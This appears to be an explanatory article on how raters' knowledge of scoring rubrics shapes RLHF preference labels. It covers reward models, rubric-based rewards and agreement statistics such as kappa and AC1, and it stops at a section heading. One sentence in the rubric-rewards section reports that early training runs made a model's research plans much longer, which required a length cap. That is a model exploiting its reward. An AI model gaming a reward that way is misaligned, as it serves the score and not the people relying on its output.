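# Interpreting Human Preference Labels When Raters Know the Scoring Rubric

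## Preference labels, rubrics and what a rater may know

A preference label records which of two outputs from an AI model a person judged better. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, collect many of these labels to compare and train models. The people who supply the labels are called raters (also "annotators" or "labellers"). Some raters work from a rubric, a written list of criteria for judging outputs that may include points and examples. Others are asked only which output is better.

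Two preference labels that look the same in a dataset can be evidence of different things, depending partly on whether each rater had read the rubric. An uninformed rater, who has not read it, chooses an answer based on their own values. An informed rater, who has read it, may choose the same answer because the rubric's wording favors it, perhaps against their own taste.

### Two answers about painkillers

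Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether it is safe to take ibuprofen and paracetamol together. Answer A is correct and curt. It says that most adults can combine them at the doses on the packets, but that people with a stomach ulcer or kidney disease should ask a doctor before taking ibuprofen at all. Answer B is warm and longer. It sympathizes with the user's headache, explains how each drug works, and correctly states that most adults can combine them, but it leaves out the warning about ulcers and kidney disease.

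The developer's rubric has three criteria: accuracy (what the answer states is true), warnings (the answer covers the people for whom the drugs are risky) and tone (the answer is considerate and easy to read). A and B tie on accuracy, but A is better on warnings and B on tone, so the criteria alone don't settle which answer is better. Somebody has to decide how to weigh B's missing warning against its better tone. A rater who gives a holistic judgement (one overall verdict) makes that decision without stating it.

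### From a choice to a score

The usual way to train on such choices is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides it into four steps. First, raters compare outputs. Second, where several raters judged the same outputs, the developer combines their verdicts, for instance by majority vote. Third, the developer fits a reward model, a second model that gives any output a numerical score. Fourth, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring outputs more often. Some related methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the last two steps and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

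The way raters are asked for a preference affects the data. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert shows interfaces that range from a thumbs-up button to graded scales. A five-point scale with a middle option lets a rater call two responses about equal. The eight-point scale that Anthropic used for early versions of its Claude models had no middle option, so a rater with no preference still had to record one. Most developers reduce the grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, so "slightly better" and "much better" are treated the same.

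To get from these records to scores, a developer needs a preference model, a rule that links what raters value to the probability of each label. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score A − score B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If A scores one point more than B, the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The score gap can also be calculated from raters' choices. If 73 raters in 100 choose A, the odds are 73 to 27, or 2.7 to 1, and the gap is the natural logarithm of 2.7, which is about 1.

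Fitting means adjusting the scores until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. If the reward model currently scores A one point above B, it predicts a vote for A with 73% probability and a vote for B with 27%. A new vote for A therefore widens the gap only a little, while a vote for B narrows it by 2.7 times as much. These effects balance when 73% of the votes go to A, so the gap settles at 1. Only the gap has meaning, because adding ten points to both scores changes no probability.

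Different groups of people can produce that same gap. Of 100 raters, 73 might always choose A and 27 always choose B, or all 100 might waver but lean towards A. The formula treats these cases alike. If the developer takes a majority vote first, the split becomes a single win for A and the margin is lost.

The instructions also change the gap. Suppose the developer now tells raters that a missing warning outweighs everything else, and 95 in 100 choose A (the figures are invented). The fitted gap grows to about 3, although the answers are the same. A reward score therefore reflects how two outputs compare under a particular set of instructions. Lambert makes the broader point that this single number combines helpfulness, honesty, tone and length with the rater's culture, the interface and the framing of the comparison.

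### Rubric scores as rewards

A rubric can also feed training directly, with no preference label in between. A language model serves as the grader (an LLM grader) and checks an output against each criterion, and the combined result becomes the reward. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training models that write research reports, the grader gives each criterion a whole number from 0 to 4. The method rescales these numbers to run from 0 to 1 and averages them by importance:

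rubric reward = sum of (weight × criterion score) / sum of weights

That average makes up half of the total reward; format, citations and use of search make up the rest. In the painkiller example, answer A might score 4 for accuracy, 4 for warnings and 1 for tone on the rubric, while B scores 4, 0 and 4. With equal weights, A gets 0.75 and B gets 0.67. If tone counts double, A gets 0.63 and B gets 0.75, so whoever sets the weights decides in advance which answer scores higher. These scores are not on the Bradley-Terry scale, so a difference of 0.08 can't be used to infer what share of people would prefer A.

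In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), Goel, Hazra and colleagues at Meta used rubric-based rewards to train a model to write research plans. For each research goal, language models extracted ten rubric items from a published paper. A frozen copy of the starting model graded every plan using the rubric, which the model being trained never saw. The rubric score was the share of items the plan satisfied. The team also had to cap the length of plans because early training runs made them much longer. Humans took part only in the final evaluation, where machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of goals and approved 84% of the rubrics. The 84% figure measures approval of the criteria, not how well the grader applied them. *Autorubric* (2026) describes such rewards as "interpretable but not deterministically verifiable", meaning that a developer can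 read which criterion an output failed, but no program can confirm that the grader was right.

Rubrics can also be learned from preference labels. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write rubrics using pairs of reports that human raters have compared. The model earns reward when its rubric ranks the report that people preferred above the one they rejected. The labels are used as evidence of which criteria matter to people, so it is important to know what instructions the raters had. If the raters had worked from a rubric, the model would partly be recovering that rubric, which would then be presented as human preference.

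### Three things a rater may know

"Knowing the scoring rubric" can cover three separate pieces of knowledge.

The first thing a rater may know is the criteria. A rater who knows that warnings count toward the score may notice a missing warning in answer B that they would otherwise have overlooked, or may give it more weight than they personally think it deserves.

Raters may also know how the developer checks their work. Many developers compare a rater's labels with those of other raters, or with "gold" labels that the developer's staff wrote beforehand. A rater who knows this has a reason to choose the answer the checker probably expects.

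A rater who knows that the labels will be used to train a model may choose based on how the labels will affect it. For example, the rater might mark A as better to teach the model to include warnings, even if B was more pleasant to read.

A developer can give raters any one of these three kinds of information without the others. Coyne treats the instructions to raters and the validation of their labels as separate design decisions, and also shows how the wording of a question can disclose how the labels will be used. Raters asked to "Evaluate whether this output is offensive" don't learn the use, but raters asked "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" do, even though the question adds no criteria. The rubric writers for *ARISE-RL* (2026), a method for training AI agents, openly received two of the three kinds, through a handbook with scoring scales and worked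 examples and an account of the study's purpose. These six people were domain experts and colleagues of the researchers, so their position differed considerably from that of a crowd worker on a labelling platform.

Coyne reviews two well-known projects from 2022 that differ widely on the first two kinds of knowledge. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI's researchers wrote labelling instructions, answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, and screened applicants partly by whether they agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time. They stated that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Anthropic's researchers mostly let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement, though they too kept a chat channel for hard cases. Because the projects differed in both instructions and checking, comparing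 their labels could not isolate the effect of either. Raters also may not know everything a developer does, and a 75% threshold can change how a rater behaves only if the rater has heard of it or guesses that something like it exists.

Raters can also know the criteria to different degrees. InstructGPT's raters had instructions to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that a rater could read that as company policy, community standards or a request for a personal view. A rater judging answer B would know that harm matters, but not whether the developer counts a missing warning about ulcers as harm.

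### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how closely repeated or independent judgements of the same item agree. Researchers usually report it as agreement beyond chance, with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa. Validity is how well a label reflects the quality the developer wants to measure.

A rubric can raise agreement among raters while ruining the validity of their labels. If fifty raters are told to judge the painkiller answers by tone alone, nearly all of them will choose B, and almost all the labels will be wrong as a measure of which answer is safer. Random error tends to cancel when many people judge the same pair, but adding raters doesn't remove an error that they all take from the same instruction.

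Whether a label is valid also depends on what the developer wants from it, and Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. In the first, raters extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. A correct label is then the one the designers would have given, and gold labels are a sensible check. In the second, raters supply evidence about a fact or about what some population thinks. In the third, raters have authority to decide, as a representative sample of the public, so there is no outside standard for them to match. Agreement between raters supports the labels when the target is the designers' standard or a fact, but it is a poor test when the target is the spread of opinion in a population, because disagreement is then part of the finding.

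The painkiller answers raise both sorts of question. Whether B omits the warning has a right answer, so if raters disagree, some of them are mistaken. People may split 60 to 40 on whether B's tone is pleasant, and that split may itself be the right answer. A rubric that defined "pleasant" tightly would raise agreement but hide the split. Coyne recommends dividing the task into dimensions and choosing the raters' role separately for each, which fits this case well. The argument is conceptual, though. Coyne suggests that vague instructions may partly explain the low agreement in published work, but does not test this.

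### What developers disclose

Outsiders can seldom see the instructions given to raters of commercial models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, one of which covers the instructions a developer gives to its main sources of human-generated data. Across the twelve data acquisition indicators, which include this one, the average score was 31%, with Anthropic at 25% and OpenAI at 8%. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, on Claude 4, gives the instructions indicator a zero. The model's system card mentions workers who do "preference selection", and the instructions in Anthropic's older papers earned no credit because it is unclear whether they are still in use. The system card for the later Claude Opus 4.8 repeats the clause about workers almost word for word, according to a copy on ConductAtlas,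 a site that compares platform policies. Anthropic's *model training notice* gives slightly more information, listing quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy among reviewers' criteria without explaining them. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* lists the instructions for o3 as "Not disclosed". OpenAI published its InstructGPT instructions in 2022 but later deleted them, according to Lambert, who hosts a recovered copy and describes such documents as "normally never seen outside the lab". Research papers on rubric rewards are much more open. Goel and colleagues, for example, released their rubrics and printed the grader's prompt. But the grading method published for a research model does not show which rubrics, if any, shape the rewards of a company's flagship model. The two Stanford entries on instructions also do not record whether the people who compare outputs for Claude or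 o3 know how their work is checked or what their labels will train.

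## How agreement between raters is measured

Papers that release labelled data often report agreement between raters as a single number, such as "kappa = 0.44". *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to choosing agreement statistics for language data, points out that this number depends on how balanced the labels are, how many raters there are and how fine the categories are, so it indicates reliability only in a particular setting. This matters for rubrics because detailed guidelines tend to raise agreement and can also change which labels are common.

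### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two raters gave the same label. Raters can score well on it without reading anything. Two raters who toss coins will agree on about half the items. If both mark a criterion as "met" on a random nine items in ten, they will agree on about 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

Cohen's kappa allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

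Chance agreement is the agreement the two raters would reach if each assigned labels at random but kept their own overall label frequencies. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

Suppose two raters compare 100 pairs of answers (the figures here are invented):

| | Rater 2: first answer better | Rater 2: second answer better |
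|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: first answer better | 45 | 5 |
| Rater 1: second answer better | 5 | 45 |

Two raters agree on 90 of 100 pairs. Each rater picked the first answer 50 times, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

Now the same two people check 100 answers about painkillers against the warnings criterion alone:

| | Rater 2: met | Rater 2: not met |
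|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: met | 85 | 5 |
| Rater 1: not met | 5 | 5 |

The raters again agree on 90 of the 100 items, but each marked "met" 90 times, so chance agreement is 0.82. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.44, meaning that they achieved 8 of the 18 percentage points of agreement possible above chance.

When labels are this lopsided, a few items can change kappa a lot. If both raters had passed three of the five answers they both failed, agreement would still be 90%, but kappa would drop to 0.23.

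### More raters, missing labels and graded scales

Cohen's kappa works for two raters who both label every item. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups, provided that each item gets the same number of labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula, which starts from pairs of raters. For one item with n raters:

agreement on the item = sum over labels of (votes × (votes − 1)) / (n × (n − 1))

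Fleiss' kappa starts with the share of rater pairs that agree on each item. If three raters all choose answer A, the share is (3 × 2) / (3 × 2) = 1. If they split two to one, it is (2 × 1) / (3 × 2) = 1/3, because one of the three pairs agrees. Observed agreement is the average share over all items. Chance agreement is the sum of the squared label frequencies for the whole group, and the rest of the calculation is the same as for Cohen's kappa. If three raters are unanimous on 70 of 100 items and split on the other 30, observed agreement is 0.80, and with balanced labels Fleiss' kappa is 0.60.

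Crowd data rarely have the same number of labels for every item, since workers come and go. Krippendorff's alpha can handle the gaps, as *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) notes in explaining its own choice of statistic. Its formula counts disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

It also works for graded scales, because the analyst decides how much weight to give each disagreement. For evenly spaced grades, analysts often use the squared difference. On a scale from 0 to 4, two raters who give 3 and 4 add 1 to the disagreement, while two who give 0 and 4 add 16. The basic form of Cohen's kappa treats both cases the same.

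*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a study of how to calibrate language models' judgements, reports an alpha of 0.571 for a single annotator's grade on such a scale, which is below the level that Krippendorff regards as reliable. The average grade of a panel did much better, with a reliability of 0.802 on a related statistic, the intraclass correlation. Averaging helps because one rater's harsh grade tends to offset another's generous one. A standard formula predicts the reliability of a panel of k raters from the reliability r of one:

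panel reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r at 0.571, three raters would be enough to reach 0.80. A paper can therefore report a poor figure for individual raters and a good one for panels from the same labels, so readers need to know whether the training data contain individual or panel labels. The formula assumes that the raters' errors are independent of one another.

Gwet's AC1 has the same outer form as kappa but a different chance term. *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, a paper on kappa's behavior with lopsided data, gives it as:

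chance agreement in AC1 = sum over labels of (p × (1 − p)) / (number of labels − 1)

where p is the average share of items that received the label. With two labels this comes to 2 × p × (1 − p). It is highest, at 0.5, when the labels are balanced, and shrinks towards zero as one label takes over. In kappa, chance agreement rises towards 1 in the same circumstances. For the painkiller criterion, AC1's chance term is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18) / 0.82 = 0.88.

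| Statistic | Data it suits | 45/45/5/5 | 85/5/5/5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Any labels, with no allowance for chance | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters, unordered labels, no gaps | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Fleiss' kappa | A fixed number of raters per item, unordered labels | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of raters, gaps, unordered or graded labels | 0.80 | 0.45 |
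| Gwet's AC1 | Two or more raters, unordered labels, one of them common | 0.80 | 0.88 |

### When one label is common

All the coefficients agree on the balanced table, but on the lopsided one AC1 is twice as high as kappa. Many researchers treat the low kappa as a flaw in the statistic. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study that tracks harms from AI through social media posts, two annotators checked an automated pipeline's output and judged most of it correct. Kappa fell to 0.000 in the subsets where one annotator had chosen the common label every time. The paper calls kappa "heavily deflated" and cites AC1 and raw agreement as evidence of strong reliability.

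If rater 1 marks all 100 items "correct" and rater 2 marks 95 of them "correct", they agree on 95%. Chance agreement is 1 × 0.95 + 0 × 0.05, also 95%, so kappa is 0, and it would still be 0 if rater 2 had marked 60 or 99. AC1 for the same labels is 0.95. Someone who marked every item "correct" without reading it would produce the same labels as rater 1, so those labels are no evidence that rater 1 can recognise a wrong output. AC1 is a fair description of how often a typical item gets the same label from both raters, but kappa is closer to what a developer needs if the labels are supposed to catch the rare bad answer.

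Much of the argument goes away if a paper reports agreement separately for each label:

agreement on a label = 2 × items where both raters gave it / (times rater 1 gave it + times rater 2 gave it)

In the balanced table, this is 90% for both labels. In the painkiller table, it is 94% (170/180) for "met" and 50% (10/20) for "not met". The 50% is easier to act on than either 0.44 or 0.88, because it means that when one rater reports a missing warning, the other agrees half the time.

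*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) takes the simpler precaution of reporting raw agreement beside kappa and alpha, because safety labels are often nearly all "no". Raw agreement alone would hide the problem in the painkiller table, but readers who see it beside a low kappa know to check the label counts.

Verbal grades for these numbers deserve some suspicion. The best-known scale, by Landis and Koch, runs from "slight" (up to 0.20) through "fair", "moderate" (0.41 to 0.60) and "substantial" to "almost perfect" (above 0.80). *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch themselves acknowledged the boundaries were arbitrary. Researchers also disagree about whether the scale applies to AC1. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, a study of personality disorder diagnoses, applied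 it to both statistics and graded the agreement between one pair of clinicians as "moderate" by kappa (0.565) and "substantial" by AC1 (0.757). *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* calls this use inappropriate because kappa and AC1 values are not comparable. The second view is more convincing, since the clinicians' diagnoses were the same in both calculations and only the chance term differed.

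### Choosing an answer and ticking a criterion

Preference labels and criterion labels usually differ in balance. A developer who shuffles the order in which two answers appear can expect the first answer to win about half the time. Chance agreement is then close to 0.5, and kappa becomes:

kappa = (observed agreement − 0.5) / 0.5 = 2 × observed agreement − 1

So 70% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.4, and 80% gives 0.6. The match is only approximate if raters tend to favor whichever answer comes first. Some researchers calculate this quantity even when one label is rare, and call it prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) reports it next to Cohen's kappa. The adjusted kappa is only percent agreement rescaled, so it adds no information about how the raters treat the rare label.

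Shuffling cannot balance the labels for a criterion. If most answers from a good model are accurate, "met" will be the more common label for accuracy whatever the developer does.

*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* uses both formats in one study. When annotators picked the better of two outputs, pairs of them agreed 72.1% of the time and Fleiss' kappa was 0.421, near the 0.44 that the shortcut predicts. Annotators also answered yes or no to whether an output was complete, and said yes in 11.8% of cases. Kappa for those answers was 0.411 and AC1 was 0.846, which together imply raw agreement of about 88%. Neither kappa nor raw agreement gives a sound comparison of the two formats, because the preference labels were balanced and the yes-or-no labels were mostly no. Kappa makes the formats look equally reliable, while raw agreement is 16 points higher for the yes-or-no question.

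The same problem can arise within one format when a developer rewrites the instructions. If a clearer definition of "warning" leads raters to fault fewer answers, they may agree more often than before and still get a lower kappa, because the "not met" label has become rarer. A before-and-after comparison therefore needs the label counts as well as kappa.

### Agreement in the co-scientist study

Goel and colleagues, who trained a model to write research plans, also tested whether language models could replace their human experts as graders. Three experts compared the trained and initial models' plans for each of 100 research goals, and the team checked three LLM graders against the experts' majority verdict. GPT-5-Thinking agreed with it 75.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.44. Gemini-2.5-Pro agreed almost as often, 73.9% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.27.

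Most of that gap comes from how the team recorded the choices. They recorded each one as a win for either the trained model or the initial model, and the experts mostly preferred the trained one. Gemini did too, in 80% of comparisons across the study's larger test set, against 62% for GPT-5. Two judges who favor the same model will often agree by chance, so the formula deducts more for Gemini. The published figures imply that chance agreement was about 64% for Gemini and 56% for GPT-5. If the team had instead recorded the same choices as "first plan" or "second plan" in a shuffled order, chance agreement would have been about 50% for both and the kappas about 0.48 and 0.51. A shared preference for the trained model's plans would then have counted as agreement rather than chance.

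The sample is also small. The paper gives margins of about 0.2 on either side of both kappas, so the ranges overlap widely and the difference may be due to chance. Raw agreement can be even more misleading than this. When judging which plan better addressed the requirements, Claude-4-Sonnet matched the experts' majority 78% of the time, but its kappa was −0.085, slightly worse than chance.

Goel and colleagues also compared the three graders with one another on their general guidelines. For "no ethical issues", pairs of graders mostly agreed on more than 90% of judgements, but kappa stayed below 0.25 because nearly every plan was ethically sound. For "handles all criteria", they agreed about 80% of the time, with kappas around 0.6. The graders could tell whether a plan covered the criteria, but it is hard to know whether they could recognise an unethical plan because the set contained so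 few.

The experts and graders also judged whether each plan satisfied individual rubric items. The graders agreed with the experts' majority 89 to 98% of the time when it found a violation, but only 22 to 49% of the time when it found the item satisfied.

Although the first range is high, it doesn't show that the graders are accurate, because a grader that marked every item as a violation would score 100% on it. On the initial model's plans, GPT-5's overall agreement with the experts was 39%. The published rates imply that of every 100 items, the experts passed about 78 and failed 22. GPT-5 marked nearly all of the 22 as violations, but also about 61 of the 78 that the experts had passed, so the experts agreed with only about a quarter of the violations it reported.

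The paper explains that people and models disagreed because they treated partial fulfilment differently. Both used the same rubric items, but the experts tended to pass an item if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly, while the models could pass it only if they found no breach of any of seven guidelines. The 39% agreement figure alone does not show this difference in standards, because graders who misread the plans at random could have produced the same figure.

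In another benchmark, *BLUEX v2* (Santos, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), the LLM grader erred in the opposite direction, typically by passing answers that human reviewers failed. The benchmark graded models' answers to Brazilian university entrance exams against yes-or-no criteria that a language model had drawn from the official answers. On 200 criterion labels, two human reviewers agreed with each other 94.5% of the time (kappa 0.82), and the grader agreed with them 89.5% and 87.0% of the time (kappas of 0.69 and 0.64). The match was probably better here because all three followed the same yes-or-no procedure on mostly factual points. The team had also revised the grader's prompt over several rounds by studying where it differed from human annotations.

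### Agreement with oneself

A developer can also measure test-retest consistency by showing a rater the same item twice and comparing the two labels. The same coefficients apply. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of medical scans, used Cohen's kappa and AC1 to measure agreement between different readers and between a reader's first and second readings.

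Showing raters the same item twice can distinguish the two groups described earlier that both produce a 73-to-27 split, one with fixed tastes and one that wavers. In either group, two raters drawn at random would agree on about 61% of such items (0.73² + 0.27²). On a second showing, raters with fixed tastes would always repeat their choice, while wavering raters would do so only about 61% of the time. Disagreement between raters therefore reflects a divided population only in the first group.

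*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheap way to measure how consistent each rater is. The developer repeats 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between so that the rater doesn't just remember the first answer, and collects at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. For choices between two answers, consistency is the share of repeats on which the rater made the same choice. For scores out of 100, the paper suggests counting two scores as the same if they are within about 15 points. Repeating 5% of 10,000 labels at $0.50 each would add $250 to a budget of $5,000.

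Twenty repeated items are enough to detect a rater who is guessing, since a guesser would match their earlier choices on 15 or more only about 2% of the time. They are too few to rank careful raters, because someone who repeats 80% of their choices on average would still match on 13 or fewer about 9% of the time.

Consistent raters can also be measuring the wrong thing. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each could repeat their own ratings exactly on a retest, even though the two are judging different qualities. To find such cases, the researchers recommend interviewing raters or testing statistically whether an item works differently in different groups.

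### Judgements with no stable preference behind them

The same paper's larger claim is that some ratings reflect no preference at all. It draws on survey research, beginning with the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Researchers call an answer without an opinion behind it a non-attitude. A related idea is the constructed preference, which a person forms on the spot from whatever seems relevant.

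Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a 2024 dataset in which people scored chatbot replies, for cases where one person had scored the same reply to the same prompt more than once. One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. An accurate reply about whether one can bury a geocache got 89 and 15 from the same person. A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54.

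The team sorted 44 such cases by hand. It classed 25 as non-attitudes, reasoning that nobody could have a strong enough view of a greeting to explain the scores. It classed 14 as constructed preferences, where there were reasons to rate the reply either way (the Kanye answer could be balanced or evasive). Four looked like mistakes, such as a score of 47 for a reply that only repeated the user's question. The last was a political statement on which the rater seemed to have a real but unsettled view.

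These cases show that large reversals happen, but not how often, because the team selected only cases in which the two scores were at least 15 points apart. The sorting is also a matter of interpretation, as the team accepts. For instance, the greeting scores might come from confusion about the scale.

The paper's broader rates are hard to use. It reports that the median PRISM rater gave conflicting scores to 56.4% of the similar prompts they rated, but the search matched only prompts, so the replies could differ. Of 135 conflicting pairs with identical prompts, only 65 also had identical replies. In the other 70, the rater may have liked one reply better. The counts are also inconsistent. At the same similarity threshold, the main text lists 136 conflicts among 683 pairs (20%), while an appendix lists 24,138 among 43,933 (55%).

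A rubric could make the greeting scores consistent without creating a preference. If the instructions say that a polite greeting earns 80, informed raters will give it 80 every time, and their consistency would be evidence that they had read the instructions.

### When 18.6% of harm labels change

Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The data come from *PluriHarms* (2026), a benchmark in which raters living in the United States scored how harmful users' prompts were from 0 to 100, without seeing any model's reply.

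The raters never saw an identical prompt twice, so this part of the paper uses a substitute for retesting. The team grouped prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm and calculated, for each rater and theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance in random sets of the same rater's scores

A ratio well below 1 means the rater scored prompts on the same theme more alike than randomly selected prompts. Most raters' ratios averaged below 1. The team split the raters at the median, and the more consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points higher. It then drew five raters at a time, took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50, and compared the results. Seventeen verdicts changed when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did. The paper doesn't explain how these counts lead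 to 18.6%.

A more basic problem with the ratio is that prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. A careful rater who gives 10 to a mild question about privacy and 90 to a request for help with stalking will have a high variance within the theme, and the filter may remove that person for making a correct distinction. The 18.6% therefore shows that verdicts depend on which raters a developer keeps, but not that the verdicts became more accurate. The paper leaves open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

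Better evidence of instability comes from three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that made the same request in different words. In 16.7% of these comparisons, a rater's two scores were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. The percentage could easily differ for other prompts, because there were only three pairs and a single researcher had judged them equivalent.

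But PluriHarms also found that models predicted the scores better when they took account of the individual rater than when they modeled the consensus, which would not happen if most scores were random. Ghafouri and colleagues, who don't claim that most scores are random, expect raters to have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better and attribute the problem to vague or value-laden questions.

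### Estimating errors without an answer key

A developer who has several labels per item but no correct answers to check them against can take a majority vote, which gives every rater the same weight. A method that A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published in 1979 instead estimates the correct labels and each rater's error rates together, using only the raters' labels.

Take three raters who mark the warnings criterion as "met" or "not met" on many answers. The method has four steps.

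1. Make a first guess at the true labels, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat that guess as correct and count each rater's errors, separately for each label. If the guess has 50 answers as "not met" and a rater marked 15 of them "met", that rater's error rate on "not met" answers is 30%. Also count how common each label is.
3. Use those rates to work out, for every answer, the probability that the true label is "met".
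4. Return to step 2 with the new probabilities, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 is where the method departs from majority vote. Suppose rater 1 is wrong 5% of the time on either label, raters 2 and 3 are wrong 30% of the time, and the two labels are equally common. Rater 1 marks an answer "not met" and the others mark it "met". The odds that it is truly "met" are:

(0.05 / 0.95) × (0.70 / 0.30) × (0.70 / 0.30) = 0.29

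That gives "met" a probability of 22%, so "not met" is the better estimate even though two of the three raters chose "met". In the next round, this answer counts as 0.78 of a "not met" and 0.22 of a "met", which slightly raises the estimated error rates of raters 2 and 3. Keeping separate error rates for each label also lets the method correct for a rater who is merely strict.

Multiplying the three fractions is valid only if the raters' errors are independent given the true label. Two raters who each miss a warning one time in ten would then both miss the same warning one time in a hundred. If all the raters have a reason to make the same mistake, the calculation counts their agreement as several pieces of evidence when it is only one.

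Suppose every rater prefers answer B, the warm one without the warning, because the developer's rubric has no criterion for warnings. The labels would be the same if B were the better answer and every rater had judged it correctly. The method uses only the labels, so in both cases it rates B as better and the raters as accurate. If one rater instead noticed the missing warning and chose A, the method would estimate a high error rate for that rater and give their labels less weight on other items. More raters make this worse, because each additional vote for B increases the estimated certainty that B is better.

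The method also assumes that a true label exists, so when raters judge tone, it assigns high error rates to those with minority tastes. Ghafouri and colleagues make a related objection to all methods of this kind: they assume that each rater has a preference to recover.

Only information from outside the labels, such as a pharmacist's judgement of the same two answers, can reveal a mistake that the raters share. The pharmacist would have to judge the answers without the developer's rubric, because a check using the same incomplete criteria would pass answer B again.

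## How knowing the criteria changes a rater's judgement

One way to measure how a rubric affects labels is to give similar groups of people the same items with different instructions. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) did this with hate speech in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. They randomly assigned 60 crowd workers in the United Kingdom to three equal groups and asked each group to mark the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful.

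### Three groups and the same 200 posts

The own-view group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?", with a request to ignore what other people might think. The guidelines group answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with a link to detailed criteria and a request to set their own feelings aside. The definition group answered that same question with only a short definition: a post is hate speech if it is abusive and targets a protected group, or targets someone for belonging to one.

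| Group | What raters had | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own view | A request for their personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Guidelines | Detailed criteria | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Definition | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

If the raters had split 17 to 3 on each of the 200 posts, average agreement between pairs of raters would be 73%. A 19-to-1 split on every post would give 90%, and the guidelines group came closer to unanimity than that. The published figures imply that each group gave its more common label to roughly 80% of the posts, so the rise in kappa isn't explained by more balanced labels, which can also raise it.

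The definition group tested whether a few words about criteria are enough to guide raters, and they were not. Its raters agreed with each other no more than those who gave their own opinions, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. Röttger and colleagues conclude that raters with little guidance fall back on their personal views even when asked about criteria. A dataset's documentation may therefore mention a definition even though the labels are effectively those of uninformed raters.

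The definition group was not asked to set feelings aside, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of the guidelines from the effect of that request. The guidelines are the more likely cause, because a rater who sets their feelings aside still needs something else to judge by.

A short definition of hate speech leaves many questions open. In *Hate Speech Criteria*, Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues (2022) list five that a definition has to settle: which groups count as targets, whether dominant groups are included, whether it matters who is speaking, what in the text must connect the abuse to the group, and what consequences the words could have. For example, they would not count "They should lock you up!" as hate speech, even if the person addressed belongs to a protected group, but would count it if the speaker added a slur against that group. The definition in the experiment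 requires a connection to a group but does not specify what evidence of one is enough. It also names women as an example of a protected group without listing the others. Legal definitions differ on which groups they protect, as Belgian law protects people on the basis of their language and Dutch law does not.

Khurana and colleagues expect a clear definition to confine disagreement to borderline cases. Röttger and colleagues deliberately chose borderline posts, on which three earlier raters working from a brief definition had split two to one. But most of these posts stopped being borderline once raters had detailed guidelines, so whether a case is borderline depends partly on the instructions. The selection also limits how far the numbers generalize. Many ordinary posts are plainly hateful or plainly harmless, so raters already agree fairly well without guidelines, and a rubric has less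 room to raise agreement.

Röttger and colleagues measured only reliability and did not report how often the guidelines group applied the criteria correctly. That group's labels also do not show what its raters believed, because a rater who marked a post "not hateful" may have found it hateful and followed the instructions.

### Judging features and judging violations

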